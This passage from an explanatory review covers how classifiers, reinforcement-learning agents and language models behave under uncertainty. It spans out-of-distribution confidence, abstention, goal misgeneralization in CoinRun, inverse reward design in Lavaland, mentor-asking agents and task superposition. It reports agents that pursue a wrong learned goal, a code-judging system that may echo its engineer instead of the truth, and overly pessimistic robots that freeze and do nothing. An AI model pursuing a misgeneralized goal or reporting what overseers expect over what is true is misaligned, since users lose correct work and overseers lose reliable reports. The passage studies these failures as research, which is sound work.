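Hein's theorem is about inputs that grow in a fixed direction, while Kang's experiments use pictures of limited brightness that look less and less like the training data. In the simplified network without biases, doubling every number in the input doubles every score, so the same network can show overconfidence on very large inputs and fading on unfamiliar pictures. Kang's theory avoids this overconfidence by limiting the size of the input.

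The dog, cat and horse example can show both effects. Suppose the biases alone produce the training frequencies, and a typical photograph of a cat adds 4 to the score for "cat". The table shows what happens as that added amount increases or decreases.

| Added to the "cat" score | Dog | Cat | Horse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.1% | 99.9% | 0.0% |
| 4 (typical cat) | 3% | 96% | 1% |
| 2 | 17% | 76% | 7% |
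| 0.5 | 42% | 41% | 17% |
| 0 | 50% | 30% | 20% |

Classifiers become more confident on Hein's inputs and less confident on most of Kang's. When confidence is low enough, the top answer changes to "dog" only because dogs were more common in the training data.

Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, also conclude that both results are correct in their own settings. They argue that outputs grow without bound when nothing in the network limits their size. They trained a small network to square numbers between −3 and 3. Given 200, it output about 1,100 instead of 40,000, because it extended a straight line while the true curve kept getting steeper. They correctly add that softmax probabilities cannot grow this way, but this doesn't resolve the conflict, since a probability can still be wrongly close to 100%.

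### A hedge over the training categories

An output of 50% dog, 30% cat and 20% horse is a hedge only among the categories the classifier was trained on. If the picture shows an aeroplane, a system that used these probabilities to make a hedged prediction would give it about a 50% chance of barking. A blurred photograph of a real dog could produce the same output, so the probabilities alone can't show whether a picture is unclear or fits none of the categories.

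The drift can make a classifier more confident. If 95% of the scans used to train a medical classifier were healthy, its optimal constant solution would be 95% "healthy", so it could answer more confidently on an unfamiliar scan than on a familiar borderline one. Rocha and colleagues consider a plausible constant more dangerous in some respects than an absurd number, because people are less likely to suspect it.

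In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested how well low confidence identifies unfamiliar pictures. They used 14 classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and set the confidence threshold to accept 95% of familiar pictures. On average, over 60% of unfamiliar pictures also passed. The threshold also wrongly rejected some familiar pictures containing several objects, because the classifiers had low confidence in any single label.

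Training does not push a classifier to learn features it doesn't need to separate its own categories. Li and colleagues trained one on pictures of aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. Its features for dogs overlapped heavily with those for cats, and a standard method of detecting unfamiliar features did barely better than chance. Larger models learned more of the features needed to detect new objects, but even the largest one tested could not fully separate familiar from unfamiliar pictures.

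Adding an "other" category helped only with objects similar to its training examples. The researchers trained a classifier to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other". It could then assign bottles and cans to "other", but it had trouble with hamsters and mice, which resemble porcupines more than cups.

The network may still contain some of the missing information. In *COSTARR*, Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025) argue that small weights suppress features that do little to separate the known categories but could reveal a new one. Their method compares features before and after this suppression and detects new categories better than earlier methods.

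### Making the default a cautious action

If the output drifts towards a predictable default, a designer can try to make that default safe. Kang and colleagues let a network decline to answer. They trained it with squared error to predict each option's reward, which was +1 for a right answer, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for declining. The system then chose the option with the highest predicted reward.

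The default prediction for each option is its average reward in the training data. For the dogs, cats and horses, the defaults are 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−4) = −1.5 for "dog", −2.5 for "cat" and −3 for "horse". Declining has a reward of 0, so the classifier declines as the signal fades. With ten equally common categories, as in one of Kang's experiments, the default for every answer is −3.5.

On four datasets, this system declined more often as the pictures became more unusual, while an ordinary classifier almost never declined. They earned similar rewards on familiar pictures, but this system did increasingly better on unusual ones. The comparison favored this system because the ordinary classifier was not instructed to decline when its confidence was low. Under Chow's rule, these rewards would require it to answer only above 80% confidence. Kang and colleagues also tested a classifier with the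 best possible threshold, tuned on the unusual pictures themselves, to find an upper limit on the rewards. They say their own method is probably not the best available.

How cautious the default is also depends on the rewards. In the medical scan example, always answering "healthy" would earn 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−4) = 0.75 on average, so the system would drift towards "healthy" instead of declining. The penalty for a wrong answer would have to be more than 19 to prevent this.

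In some cases the drift did not occur. When Kang and colleagues slightly altered pictures of digits in ways calculated to cause errors, the signal inside the network became stronger and the outputs moved away from the optimal constant solution. In another test, a network that estimated ages drifted as expected when the researchers blurred the faces, but gave higher ages when they added specks of noise. The researchers suspect that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. A cautious default offers little protection against pictures that look very strange to a person but still contain plenty of what the network responds to.

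### Defaults in language models

A language model predicts the next token, a word or part of a word, and is usually trained with cross-entropy, so its optimal constant solution is the frequency of each token in the training text. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, found that models' predictions move towards these frequencies when the models are very uncertain. They also identified individual units in the network that push the output towards or away from these frequencies. *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) also reports that language models encode these frequencies and moderate their influence.

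Further training can give a language model a more useful default answer than common words. In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) trained the model Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions. When the answers to unfamiliar training questions were half B and half C, the model moved towards an even split between B and C on new unfamiliar questions. In a similar test with trivia questions, they replaced the answers to unfamiliar training questions with "I don't know", and the model increasingly gave that reply to other unfamiliar questions. Spreading the same number of "I don't know" replies at random over the training questions did not have this effect, so the default came from the unfamiliar examples rather than the training set as a whole.

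Rewards worked in the same way. A right answer scored 2 and a wrong one −3, so a random guess among four options scored 0.25 × 2 + 0.75 × (−3) = −1.75 on average. The model guessed on unfamiliar questions when declining to answer also scored −3, but increasingly declined when doing so scored 0.

### Backing off to a broader category

A classifier that can't tell whether a picture shows a dog or a cat can still answer "animal". This is a hedged action, because the answer is right in both cases. *Hedging Your Bets* (Deng, Krause and colleagues) proposed using a hierarchy of categories to choose how specific an answer should be. *Hierarchical Selective Classification* (Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2024) developed the idea further.

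One method gives a broad category the total probability of all the specific categories within it. It starts with the most likely specific category and moves up the hierarchy until the probability passes a threshold. In one example, a classifier labels a Labrador a golden retriever but gives that label a probability of only 29%, and moving up the hierarchy produces a less specific but correct answer. In another, a classifier gives each of three kinds of malignant tumour a 33% probability for the same brain scan. A system limited to specific answers might decline to classify it, but "malignant" has a probability of 99%, which is enough to alert a doctor.

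Classifiers must give broader answers to be more accurate. Goren and colleagues measure specificity on a scale from 0, for an answer that covers every category, to 1, for a single category. The table shows the average specificity for 1,115 ImageNet classifiers and how many of ImageNet's 1,000 categories an answer that specific would cover.

| Target accuracy | Average specificity | Categories covered at that specificity |
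|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.87 | About 2 |
| 95% | 0.76 | About 5 |
| 99% | 0.40 | About 63 |
| 99.5% | 0.26 | About 166 |

Raising accuracy from 95% to 99% therefore loses much more detail than raising it from 90% to 95%. Whether the loss matters depends on the decision. "Animal" may be enough for a driver who needs to brake, but a vet choosing a dose needs to know what kind of animal it is.

The researchers set each classifier's threshold using 5,000 labelled pictures. As with conformal prediction, the accuracy guarantee doesn't cover unfamiliar pictures. Backing off can still help with some of these. A classifier trained only on dogs, cats and horses would be right to call a fox an animal. But its three probabilities always add up to 100%, so if it backs off far enough, it will also call an aeroplane an animal and give that label a probability of 100%.

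## Agents unsure what they should pursue: CoinRun and Lavaland

A system can recognise everything around it and still be unsure what goal to pursue. This happens in reinforcement learning, where an agent tries out actions and training strengthens the ones that earn reward. The rewards often fit more than one goal. While those goals call for the same behaviour, nobody can tell which one the agent has learned by watching it.

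### The coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a simple video game with automatically generated levels. The player starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents on 100,000 levels in which the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. Collecting it ended the level and earned 10 points, the only points available. "Get the coin" and "go to the end" therefore led to the same behaviour and the same reward. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agents still dodged the obstacles but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

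Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization. The agent keeps its skills in new conditions but uses them to pursue a goal that matched the intended one only during training. They distinguish this from a capability failure, in which the agent dies or gets stuck. Goal misgeneralization may be more dangerous, because a capable agent with the wrong goal can do more harm than an incompetent one can by accident.

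In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained an agent in the same way and tested it on 50,000 levels with the coin in random places. The agent collected the coin in 59% of levels, but a crude program that only moved or jumped to the right collected it in 55.5%, so most of the coins the agent collected were probably just in its way. In one level, it kept jumping against the end wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

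"Go to the wall" also fitted the training levels, so Langosco and colleagues tested it by making the end wall passable. The agent ran through the wall all 114 times it got there, which means "move right" describes its behaviour better. But the agent's network also contains a critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come. The critic gave its highest estimates just before the wall, with or without a coin there, so it had learned a different substitute for the coin than the part of the network that chooses actions.

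### Moving the coin in a few training levels

Goal misgeneralization became much less common when Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, and it fell further as that share grew. A little variety helped less in a maze game, where they trained agents to find a piece of cheese that could lie anywhere within a region in the top right corner. The agents kept relying on the cheese's position unless that region was quite large.

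Moving the coin in a small share of training levels might not be enough to teach an agent to pursue it. An agent that always runs right still collects about 55.5% of the moved coins. If 2% of levels have a moved coin, a rough calculation puts that agent's loss at only 0.02 × 44.5%, or about 0.9%, of the available reward. Training that stops within 1% of the best possible score could therefore produce either an agent that pursues the coin or one that only runs right.

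Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) prove a general version of this in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, the two goals conflict in a share α of the training levels, and training may stop anywhere within ε of the best average score. If α is no larger than ε, training can end with an agent that pursues the wrong goal everywhere. In their tests in small grid worlds, a mouse that usually found cheese in the top left corner kept going to the corner unless about 10% of the training levels had the cheese elsewhere. In a similar game where the cheese usually lay on a dish, it was enough to put the cheese elsewhere in 1% of the levels.

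Their remedy is to choose the training levels by regret, which is the best possible score on a level minus the agent's score. A mouse that always goes to the corner has no regret when the cheese is there and a lot when it is somewhere else. A program that selects levels with high regret will therefore keep choosing ones that expose the wrong goal, even if the designers never thought of that goal. Training that makes the largest regret as small as possible is called minimax regret. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that an agent within ε of the best possible result on this measure also scores within ε of the best on any mix of the available levels.

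In the corner game, every version of this method worked when 1% of the levels had the cheese elsewhere. The most advanced version worked in all three games even when the goals conflicted in only one level in 100,000. But it used the best possible score for each level, which a real designer would rarely know. Other versions estimated that score from the agent's best attempts. This failed in a game where the agent earned rewards for opening chests with keys. Agents had learned to collect too many keys, and when chests were scarce, they rarely did well enough by chance to show how much higher they could score. In that game, one version did worse than ordinary training.

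The method also requires that designers can generate levels in which the goals conflict and can reward the agent correctly in them. When every training level had the cheese in the corner, the method worked only if the program could move the cheese when editing levels.

### When no training level separates the goals

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prove a lemma about training that never separates two goals. Call the intended goal U and the other goal V. The lemma makes three assumptions:

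1. In every training condition, exactly the same ways of acting are best for U and for V.
2. In some other condition, every way of acting that is best for V is very bad for U.
3. The training method may produce any agent that acts optimally for U in all the training conditions.

Training may therefore produce an agent that pursues V in new conditions. By the first assumption, an agent that does the best thing for V everywhere also does the best thing for U during training, so by the third assumption, training may produce it. By the second assumption, this agent will do very badly at U in some new conditions.

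The proof is short because most of the conclusion follows from the third assumption. The lemma shows that the wrong goal is possible but gives no probability for it, and real training methods do favour some goals over others. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line and then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem 89% of the time, although its rewards had not favoured colour over shape. A designer would have to find out which goal training favours before relying on that preference, and in CoinRun training favoured the wrong one.

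Friedl and colleagues use the lemma to study honesty. Suppose an engineer trains an AI system to judge whether pieces of code are correct, and every label the engineer gives is right. A system that says what is true then earns the same reward as one that says what the engineer would say. The two would give different answers about code with faults too subtle for the engineer to find, which is where an honest answer would be most useful.

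### Two reward hypotheses for CoinRun

If the training data cannot settle the goal, an agent can at least avoid settling on one too early. Armstrong and colleagues did this for CoinRun with an algorithm called ACE. It worked as follows:

1. The agent trained on levels with the coin at the end, and recorded which situations earned a reward.
2. It explored 50 levels with moved coins, without receiving any rewards, and saved images from the first 50 time steps of each.
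3. ACE compared the old and new images and produced two hypotheses about what earned the reward. One matched reaching the right-hand end and the other matched getting the coin.
4. The agent either pursued the average of the two rewards or showed a person one typical image for each and asked which was right.

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Program that only moves right | 55.5% |
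| Ordinary agent | 59.1% |
| Agent pursuing the average of both rewards | 65.4% |
| Agent pursuing the reward a person chose | 71.7% |

Averaging works better here than it does for steering around an obstacle, because the agent averages rewards rather than actions. It can then look for a route that scores well on both rewards, such as one that picks up the coin on the way to the end. Asking which reward was right worked even better. A one-bit answer was enough, but only because ACE had already narrowed the possibilities to two, one of which was right.

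The best agent still missed the coin in 28% of levels, although the paper's full title refers to solving goal misgeneralization. The comparison also favoured the ACE agents, because they had seen levels with moved coins before the test. ACE is proprietary, so outsiders cannot easily check how it found the right pair of hypotheses or whether it would do so in a less tidy game.

### Heads that agree on old data and differ on new

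*Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) presents a method with a similar aim for images and text. It gives the example of a classifier trained on cows standing on grass and camels on sand, which could score perfectly by recognising either the animals or the backgrounds. Similarly, many chest X-rays of patients with a collapsed lung also show the drain that doctors use to treat it, so a classifier may learn to detect the drain and then miss patients who still need treatment.

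Their method, DivDis, trains one network with two or more output layers, called heads. It trains every head to give the right answers on the labelled training pictures, and trains the heads to give statistically independent answers on unlabelled pictures from the new setting.

| Unlabelled picture | Head that uses the animal | Head that uses the background | Opposite of the animal head |
|---|---|---|---|
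| Cow on grass | Cow | Cow | Camel |
| Cow on sand | Cow | Camel | Camel |
| Camel on grass | Camel | Cow | Cow |
| Camel on sand | Camel | Camel | Cow |

Rewarding disagreement alone would favour the head in the last column, which always gives the opposite label to the animal head but still relies on the animal. Requiring independence rules out this head because its label can be predicted from the animal head's, whereas the animal head's label gives no clue to the background head's. A further term in the training formula stops a head from giving every new picture the same label.

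In the second stage, DivDis finds the new pictures on which the heads' predictions differ most, and a person labels a few of them to choose a head. One labelled picture of a cow on sand can be enough. A person can also choose without new labels by looking at heat maps that show which parts of a picture each head relies on.

Lee and colleagues tested this on pictures of birds in which every training example showed a waterbird on water or a landbird on land. They measured each classifier's accuracy on the combination of bird and background where it did worst. DivDis scored 82.4%, while an ensemble of two separately trained networks scored 34.8%. Choosing the better member of an ensemble raised this only to 36.0%, because both members had learned to rely on the background. Ensembles did best in the earlier tests with corrupted images, but they help little when every member relies on the same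 misleading feature.

With four labels from the new setting, DivDis did better than two other methods did with 128. But on photographs of celebrities with a milder form of the problem, it got only 55% of the hardest group right. The best older method got 81% when its designers could use group labels to adjust its settings, and 41% when they couldn't.

The main limitation of DivDis is that it needs pictures from the new setting in advance, including some that show an animal against a background other than its usual one. A hospital can collect its own scans before it starts using a classifier, but a robot that reaches a new kind of ground has to decide what to do before anyone can collect examples.

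### What the designer's silence about lava means

In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) study this problem in a grid world called Lavaland. Alice, an engineer, wants a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. She writes a reward function that works well on her test maps, which contain only dirt, grass and the target. She never thinks of lava, so when the robot later encounters it, her reward function includes no penalty for it.

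A robot that takes the reward literally treats lava as harmless. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues propose inverse reward design, in which the robot infers what Alice wants from the reward she wrote and the maps she had in mind when she wrote it. They assume that designers tend to write rewards that produce good behaviour on the maps they test.

The intended reward gives each type of ground a weight, and a route's score is the sum of the weights of its cells. For any candidate set of weights w, let V(r, w) be the score under w of the route that the robot would take on the training map if Alice wrote the reward r. The chance that she writes r is then

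P(r given w) = e^(β × V(r, w)) ÷ sum over every reward she could write of e^(β × V(that reward, w))

The number β describes how good Alice is at choosing rewards. If it is zero, she picks at random. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each candidate after the robot has read her reward:

P(w given r) is proportional to P(r given w) × P(w)

For example, suppose the robot can reach the target over four dirt cells or two grass cells, each move carries a penalty of 1, and β is 1. The extra penalty Alice wants for each grass cell is either 0 or 3, and the robot initially considers these equally likely. She writes 3, so the robot takes the dirt route.

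| What Alice wants | Score of dirt route | Score of grass route | Chance that she writes 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grass penalty of 3 | −4 | −8 | 98% |
| No grass penalty | −4 | −2 | 12% |

The probability that she really wants the penalty is therefore 0.98 ÷ (0.98 + 0.12), or about 89%.

The robot learns nothing about lava from the same calculation. The training map has no lava, so the lava weight is multiplied by zero for every route. Alice would have been equally likely to write her reward whether she hated lava, loved it or didn't care. If the robot considered lava weights of −10, 0 and +10 equally likely before it read her reward, it still does afterwards.

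### Planning for the worst candidate

Suppose the robot now has to cross this grid, where the target is worth 10 and each move still costs 1:

| Start | Lava | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Dirt | Dirt | Dirt |

It can go straight across the lava in two moves or around it in four.

| Route | Lava is −10 | Lava is 0 | Lava is +10 | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Across the lava | −2 | 8 | 18 | 8 | −2 |
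| Around it | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

A robot that takes its reward literally crosses the lava along the middle column. So does a robot that maximises its average score, because the good and bad possibilities cancel out. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that averaging over candidate rewards is the same as planning with the average reward, so the robot's uncertainty no longer affects its choice. Their robot instead samples candidate rewards and chooses the route whose worst score across the sample is highest, which takes it around the lava. The detour is a hedge because it is acceptable whatever Alice thinks of lava.

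Averaging fails in this example only because the possible gain is as large as the possible loss. If the candidates were −100, 0 and +10, the average for crossing would be −22, and minimising expected loss would also send the robot around the lava. Worst-case planning gives the right answer here without anyone having to weigh an unfamiliar thing's possible harm against its possible benefit, but it needs at least one sampled candidate in which lava is bad.

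The robot can look for the worst candidate reward for the whole route or separately for each cell. Separate checks worked much better in the experiments. To avoid both lava and ice, a check of the whole route needs a single sampled reward that penalises both, while separate checks can use one sample that penalises lava and another that penalises ice.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested their robot on maps that were 5% lava, though the training maps had none. It entered lava less often than the robot that took its reward literally. It also handled a second problem, in which two sensors always agreed during training but disagreed about lava on the new maps. One sensor gave the same reading for lava as for the target, and the other gave the same reading as for grass. Alice's reward could have referred to either sensor, so the robot headed for a target that matched on both.

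The results were weaker when the robot first had to classify the ground as dirt, grass or target. The robot had to put lava in one of these categories, and it labeled some of the lava "target". Image classifiers have the same closed-set problem. Uncertainty about the reward helps less if the robot has already committed to a wrong category for what it sees.

### When caution leaves a robot doing nothing

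If a wall blocks the detour, the robot can cross the lava, with a worst score of −2, or stay at the start and score 0. It stays, although crossing would score 8 on average. It would stay even if only one of a thousand sampled rewards made lava bad, because it chooses by the worst score, however unlikely that score is. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their robot also avoids unfamiliar good things, such as a giant pot of gold. Such a robot might hardly move in a world full of unfamiliar things.

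Part of their answer is to choose carefully the baseline that the robot compares its options with. Suppose route A scores 3 under one candidate reward and 10 under another, while route B scores 5 and 4. If the baseline is B, A is 2 points worse in the worst case, so the robot takes B. If the baseline is A, B is 6 points worse in the worst case, so the robot takes A. The robot takes the baseline unless another option scores higher under every candidate reward.

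A robot that uses its starting position as the baseline will tend to stay there when it is very unsure. One that uses its typical behaviour in training will try to behave similarly on the new map. The second baseline worked best in Lavaland, probably because the new maps still had familiar routes to the target. The researchers expect the best baseline to vary with the situation. Staying still is a poor baseline for a robot that can do harm by blocking the way, such as a robotaxi.

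"Inverse Reward Design" also suggests that the robot could ask the designer what she meant. Later work has studied when an agent should ask and what asking can guarantee.

### A pessimist with a mentor

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an idealised agent that is unsure how the world works. It assigns a probability to each of many models of the world and updates these probabilities as it learns. It then takes the most probable models until they cover a chosen share of its belief, such as 95%, and picks the plan with the best worst-case result across those models. A higher share makes it more pessimistic.

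The agent can also let a mentor act for it, which it does when following the mentor looks sufficiently better than its own cautious plan, or when every plan of its own is worthless in the worst case. In the blocked corridor, it would hand over to the mentor instead of standing still for ever. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that its chance of handing over falls towards zero. It can also do better than the mentor. In one of their examples, the mentor flips a coin to choose between two actions, one of which earns twice as much as the other, and the agent learns to choose the better one more than half the time.

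Their main safety result concerns events that have never happened before. For any such event, they consider a model that matches the real world until the event occurs and then predicts zero reward for ever. Nothing the agent has seen can count against this disaster model more than against the truth, just as nothing on Alice's training maps could show that lava was safe. While the disaster model remains in the set the agent considers, any plan that causes the event is worthless in the worst case. The agent therefore chooses another plan or asks the mentor. The chance that it never causes the event for the first time is at least

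1 − (1 − share of belief considered) ÷ (starting probability of the disaster model)

Suppose the disaster model starts with a probability of one in 1,000. An agent that considers models holding 99.999% of its belief has at least a 99% chance of never causing the disaster. At 95%, the formula gives a negative number, so there is no guarantee. An agent may therefore have to be extremely pessimistic for the theorem to give a useful guarantee, although watching the mentor first could raise the disaster model's probability and so reduce the pessimism needed.

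The proof assumes that the true model of the world is among those the agent considers, and that the disaster is simple enough for the agent's models to represent. The designers must be able to trust the mentor not to cause the disaster, but they do not have to describe it or even think of it. The calculations are too demanding for a real computer, except with very simple sets of models. Cohen and Hutter give no limit on how long the agent takes to match the mentor.

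### Asking less often without causing a catastrophe

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) do not use a complete set of world models. They measure an agent by its chance of getting through a whole run without a catastrophe, which is the product of its chances at each step. An agent that is 99.9% safe at each step has only a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 steps. An ordinary learning algorithm can make many mistakes as long as they become rarer, but by this measure a single mistake may be enough to fail.

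Their first result is negative. In general, an agent that asks the mentor less and less often is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor could always have avoided it. More assumptions are needed to do better. One is that the mentor's way of choosing actions belongs to a known family that is simple enough to learn when mistakes are harmless. The other, called local generalization, is that advice carries over between similar situations:

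loss of safety from using the advice for situation B in situation A ≤ L × distance between A and B

L is a fixed number that the agent doesn't need to know. Under these assumptions, Plaut and colleagues give an algorithm whose rate of asking and total extra risk compared with the mentor both approach zero as the run gets longer. The agent learns only from the mentor's answers, so it never has to see how close it came to a catastrophe.

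The local generalization assumption is useful only if the robot describes its surroundings in a way that puts dangerous and safe ground far apart. If its sensors give almost the same readings for lava and red clay, advice to walk on the clay will seem to apply to the lava. The assumption then holds only if L is very large, and a very large L hardly limits the risk.

In the 2024 result, each decision is evaluated separately, although in practice one action can affect all the later ones. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to environments where an agent's actions can change its situation permanently and nobody resets it after a mistake. The algorithm's total shortfall and number of questions both grow more slowly than the length of the run, so their averages per step approach zero. This guarantee is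 weaker than the earlier one, under which the total extra risk approached zero, but it covers reward as well as safety.

These results compare the agent with its mentor, so they don't guarantee that the agent will avoid a danger that the mentor would also fail to avoid. They also depend on the mentor answering whenever the agent asks, which may not happen if many agents need help at once, as Waymo's cars did in the San Francisco blackout.

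## Language models given examples of several tasks at once

A prompt, the text a person gives to a language model, can fit several tasks, just as the training rewards in CoinRun fitted two goals. If a prompt shows some sums answered in digits and others in Spanish words, the next answer could take either form. The task is then the uncertain category, and the form of the answer is the property to predict.

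### Why a language model spreads its probability

In pre-training, the first and longest stage of training, a language model learns to give a probability to every token that could come next. As with the image classifiers, cross-entropy is lowest when the probabilities match how often each outcome occurs, but here the best probabilities depend on the text so far. If a certain kind of text continues with "8" 70% of the time and with "ocho" 30% of the time, a model that gives these tokens 70% and 30% has an average loss of 0.61. Giving them 99% and 1% raises the average to 1.39, because the loss is very high whenever "ocho" comes next.

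*Learning to Learn a Language* (2026) describes the ideal predictor for a model trained on sequences that each use a new invented language. The predictor averages the predictions of all possible languages, weighting each language by how well it explains the tokens so far. This is the law of total probability, with languages as the categories. As the sequence gets longer, the weight concentrates on the right language.

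Such a predictor can weigh only the candidates it includes. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) distinguishes a predictor limited to the tasks in its training data from one that covers the whole range those tasks were drawn from. The first has the same closed-set problem as a classifier whose only labels are "cat" and "dog".

### Prompts that mix several tasks

In *Everything Everywhere All at Once*, Xiong, Cai and colleagues (2024) tested three models that are now old, GPT-3.5, Llama-3 70B and Qwen-1.5 72B, on prompts containing examples of several tasks. In one set of prompts, the tasks were to answer a sum in digits, English words, French words or Spanish words. Each prompt had 20 examples of each task in random order, followed by a new sum. The researchers calculated the probability of each correct answer.

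In all four sets of tasks that Xiong and colleagues tried, every model typically gave substantial probability to the answers for at least two tasks, which they call task superposition. But the probabilities only loosely matched each task's share of the examples. When a quarter of the examples gave sums in digits and the rest were split equally between three forms in words, Llama-3 70B gave 52% to the digit answer for 91 + 83 and 13%, 11% and 22% to the answers in words. Qwen favoured English words, and GPT-3.5 had no strong preference. When the tasks were to name a country's capital, name its continent or capitalise its name, GPT-3.5 strongly favoured naming the capital. All three models gave almost no probability to the last letter of a word when that was one of the tasks, so part of the mismatch comes from tasks they could not do well.

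A small model followed the mixture much more closely. The researchers trained a version of GPT-2 with about 86 million parameters to copy one character from a string of eight, such as the second or the sixth. Every training prompt contained examples of only one task. When they gave the trained model prompts with equal numbers of examples of two tasks, it gave each task's answer a probability of about 50%, and these probabilities shifted with the proportions of examples.

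Dividing probability among tasks according to their share of the examples is different from weighing which single task a prompt is about. Suppose 12 of 20 examples copy the second character and eight copy the sixth. If a reasoner assumes that only one task is right and that one example in ten mistakenly shows the other, each example changes the odds by a factor of nine in favor of the task it shows. The four extra examples of the second-character task make the odds 9⁴, or 6,561, to 1, so this reasoner would be almost certain of that task. A model that follows the mixture gives it a probability of about 60%, which is correct if the task changes at random from one example to the next.

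Xiong and colleagues gave Qwen-1.5 models of several sizes prompts that mixed examples of six tasks, such as doubling a number or squaring it. The larger models generally had more of the six correct answers, one for each task, among their six most probable outputs.

### How a model could combine tasks

Xiong and colleagues proved that a transformer, the kind of network behind these models, can combine tasks in this way. Their seven-layer construction works as follows:

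1. It performs every task on every example in the prompt.
2. It checks which task reproduces the answer given in each example.
3. It averages these matches, so that a task with more matching examples gets more weight.
4. It performs every task on the new question and weights the results accordingly.

The proof shows that such a network can exist, but it doesn't show that training produces one. The researchers also examined task vectors in a real model, Llama-3 8B. These are sets of numbers inside a model that encode the task it is performing. The task vectors for mixed prompts lay between those for the separate tasks, at positions that depended on the mixture. In a related result, *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (2026) reports that the vector for a prompt with many examples is close to a weighted sum of the vectors for the individual examples.

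When Xiong and colleagues put a weighted average of two task vectors into the model, both tasks' answers became likely. But irrelevant answers were also more likely than with a real mixed prompt, and the probabilities followed the weights less closely, so averaging task vectors only partly explains how the model handles mixed prompts.

### One token turns a hedge into a commitment

The hedge usually disappears once the model produces text. Xiong and colleagues found that after the first token, the model tends to continue with a single task. They call this generation collapse. It follows from the way language models write:

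1. The model gives a probability to each possible next token.
2. A decoding rule selects one token, either by taking the most probable or by sampling, which means drawing one at random according to the probabilities.
3. The selected token becomes part of the text.
4. The model calculates new probabilities from the longer text, which now contains evidence for one of the tasks.

An experiment in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) shows how strong the last step can be. Shkolnikov told two models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, to choose one of ten options secretly and reply only "DONE". At that point the text was the same in every run, so each model was in the same state each time and no run could contain a choice of its own. When Shkolnikov later asked which option it was, the answers were spread across all ten. But once a sampled option had become part of the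 text, later answers agreed with it in about 99% of cases.

Suppose a model hedges between two forms of answer, giving 70% probability to digits and 30% to Spanish words, and these figures match the shares of users who want each. The model answers ten sums in one reply. The table compares three ways of selecting the answers, assuming that the model always keeps to the form of its first answer if its earlier answers stay in the text.

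| | Always take the top answer | Sample the first answer, then follow it | Sample every answer separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers in digits, over many replies | 100% | 70% | 70% |
| Replies that mix the two forms | 0% | 0% | 97% |
| First answer has the form the user wants | 70% | 58% | 58% |
| All ten answers have the form the user wants | 70% | 58% | 2% |

Always choosing the most probable answer gives the right answer most often, but the output never shows the remaining 30% probability, even if someone repeats the question. Sampling shows it only to someone who compares several replies, because each reply sounds equally confident. People in the hormone experiments similarly seemed to pick one species for each blood sample, but a language model also carries its pick forward to later answers.

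The table also shows why training for right answers can remove the hedge that pre-training creates by favouring accurate probabilities. If a model gets a reward of 1 for the right form and 0 for the wrong one, and it answers in digits with probability q, its average reward is 0.7q + 0.3(1 − q), or 0.3 + 0.4q. This is highest when q is 1, so the reward favours committing to the more likely answer.

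Many decoding rules discard unlikely tokens before sampling. In another of Shkolnikov's tests, a model read a log and answered a yes-or-no factual question about it. Such a rule left the false answer possible in 123 of 480 cases for Gemma and 31 of 480 for Qwen. In those cases, about one in five sampled answers was false, even when the model gave the true answer a higher probability. In the other cases, the false answer could not appear, even if the model gave it some probability. The same probabilities can therefore produce varied or identical answers, depending on the decoding rule, which is set outside the model.

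A model can express a hedge in a sentence but not in a single token. It could write that the answer is "8", or "ocho" if the user prefers Spanish, which would suit everyone, or it could ask which language to use. Either reply requires a first token that starts such a sentence, and spreading probability over "8" and "ocho" does not by itself produce that token.

### When repeated agent runs settle

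An AI agent, here a language model that uses tools over many steps, has more chances to commit. Its first search query determines which documents it reads, and those documents shape its next query. Mehta and Datta (2026), in *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, studied when repeated runs of an agent become alike. They ran an agent based on Llama-3.1-70B ten times, with sampling, on each of 100 questions that it could research with a search tool. In each step, the agent wrote a thought, took an action and read the result.

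The researchers recorded the numbers inside the model at the end of each step and measured how similar they were across the ten runs. For the 94 questions with enough data, they compared this similarity with how much the runs varied in length. At step 4, the correlation was −0.35, so runs that were more alike internally tended to vary less in length. The relationship is modest, accounting for about 12% of the variation (the correlation squared), and it was absent in the first two steps. Mehta and Datta chose step 4 after searching 55 combinations of step and layer, but the result held after they corrected for this search. They found the same pattern with two other models, and with Llama on a second set of questions.

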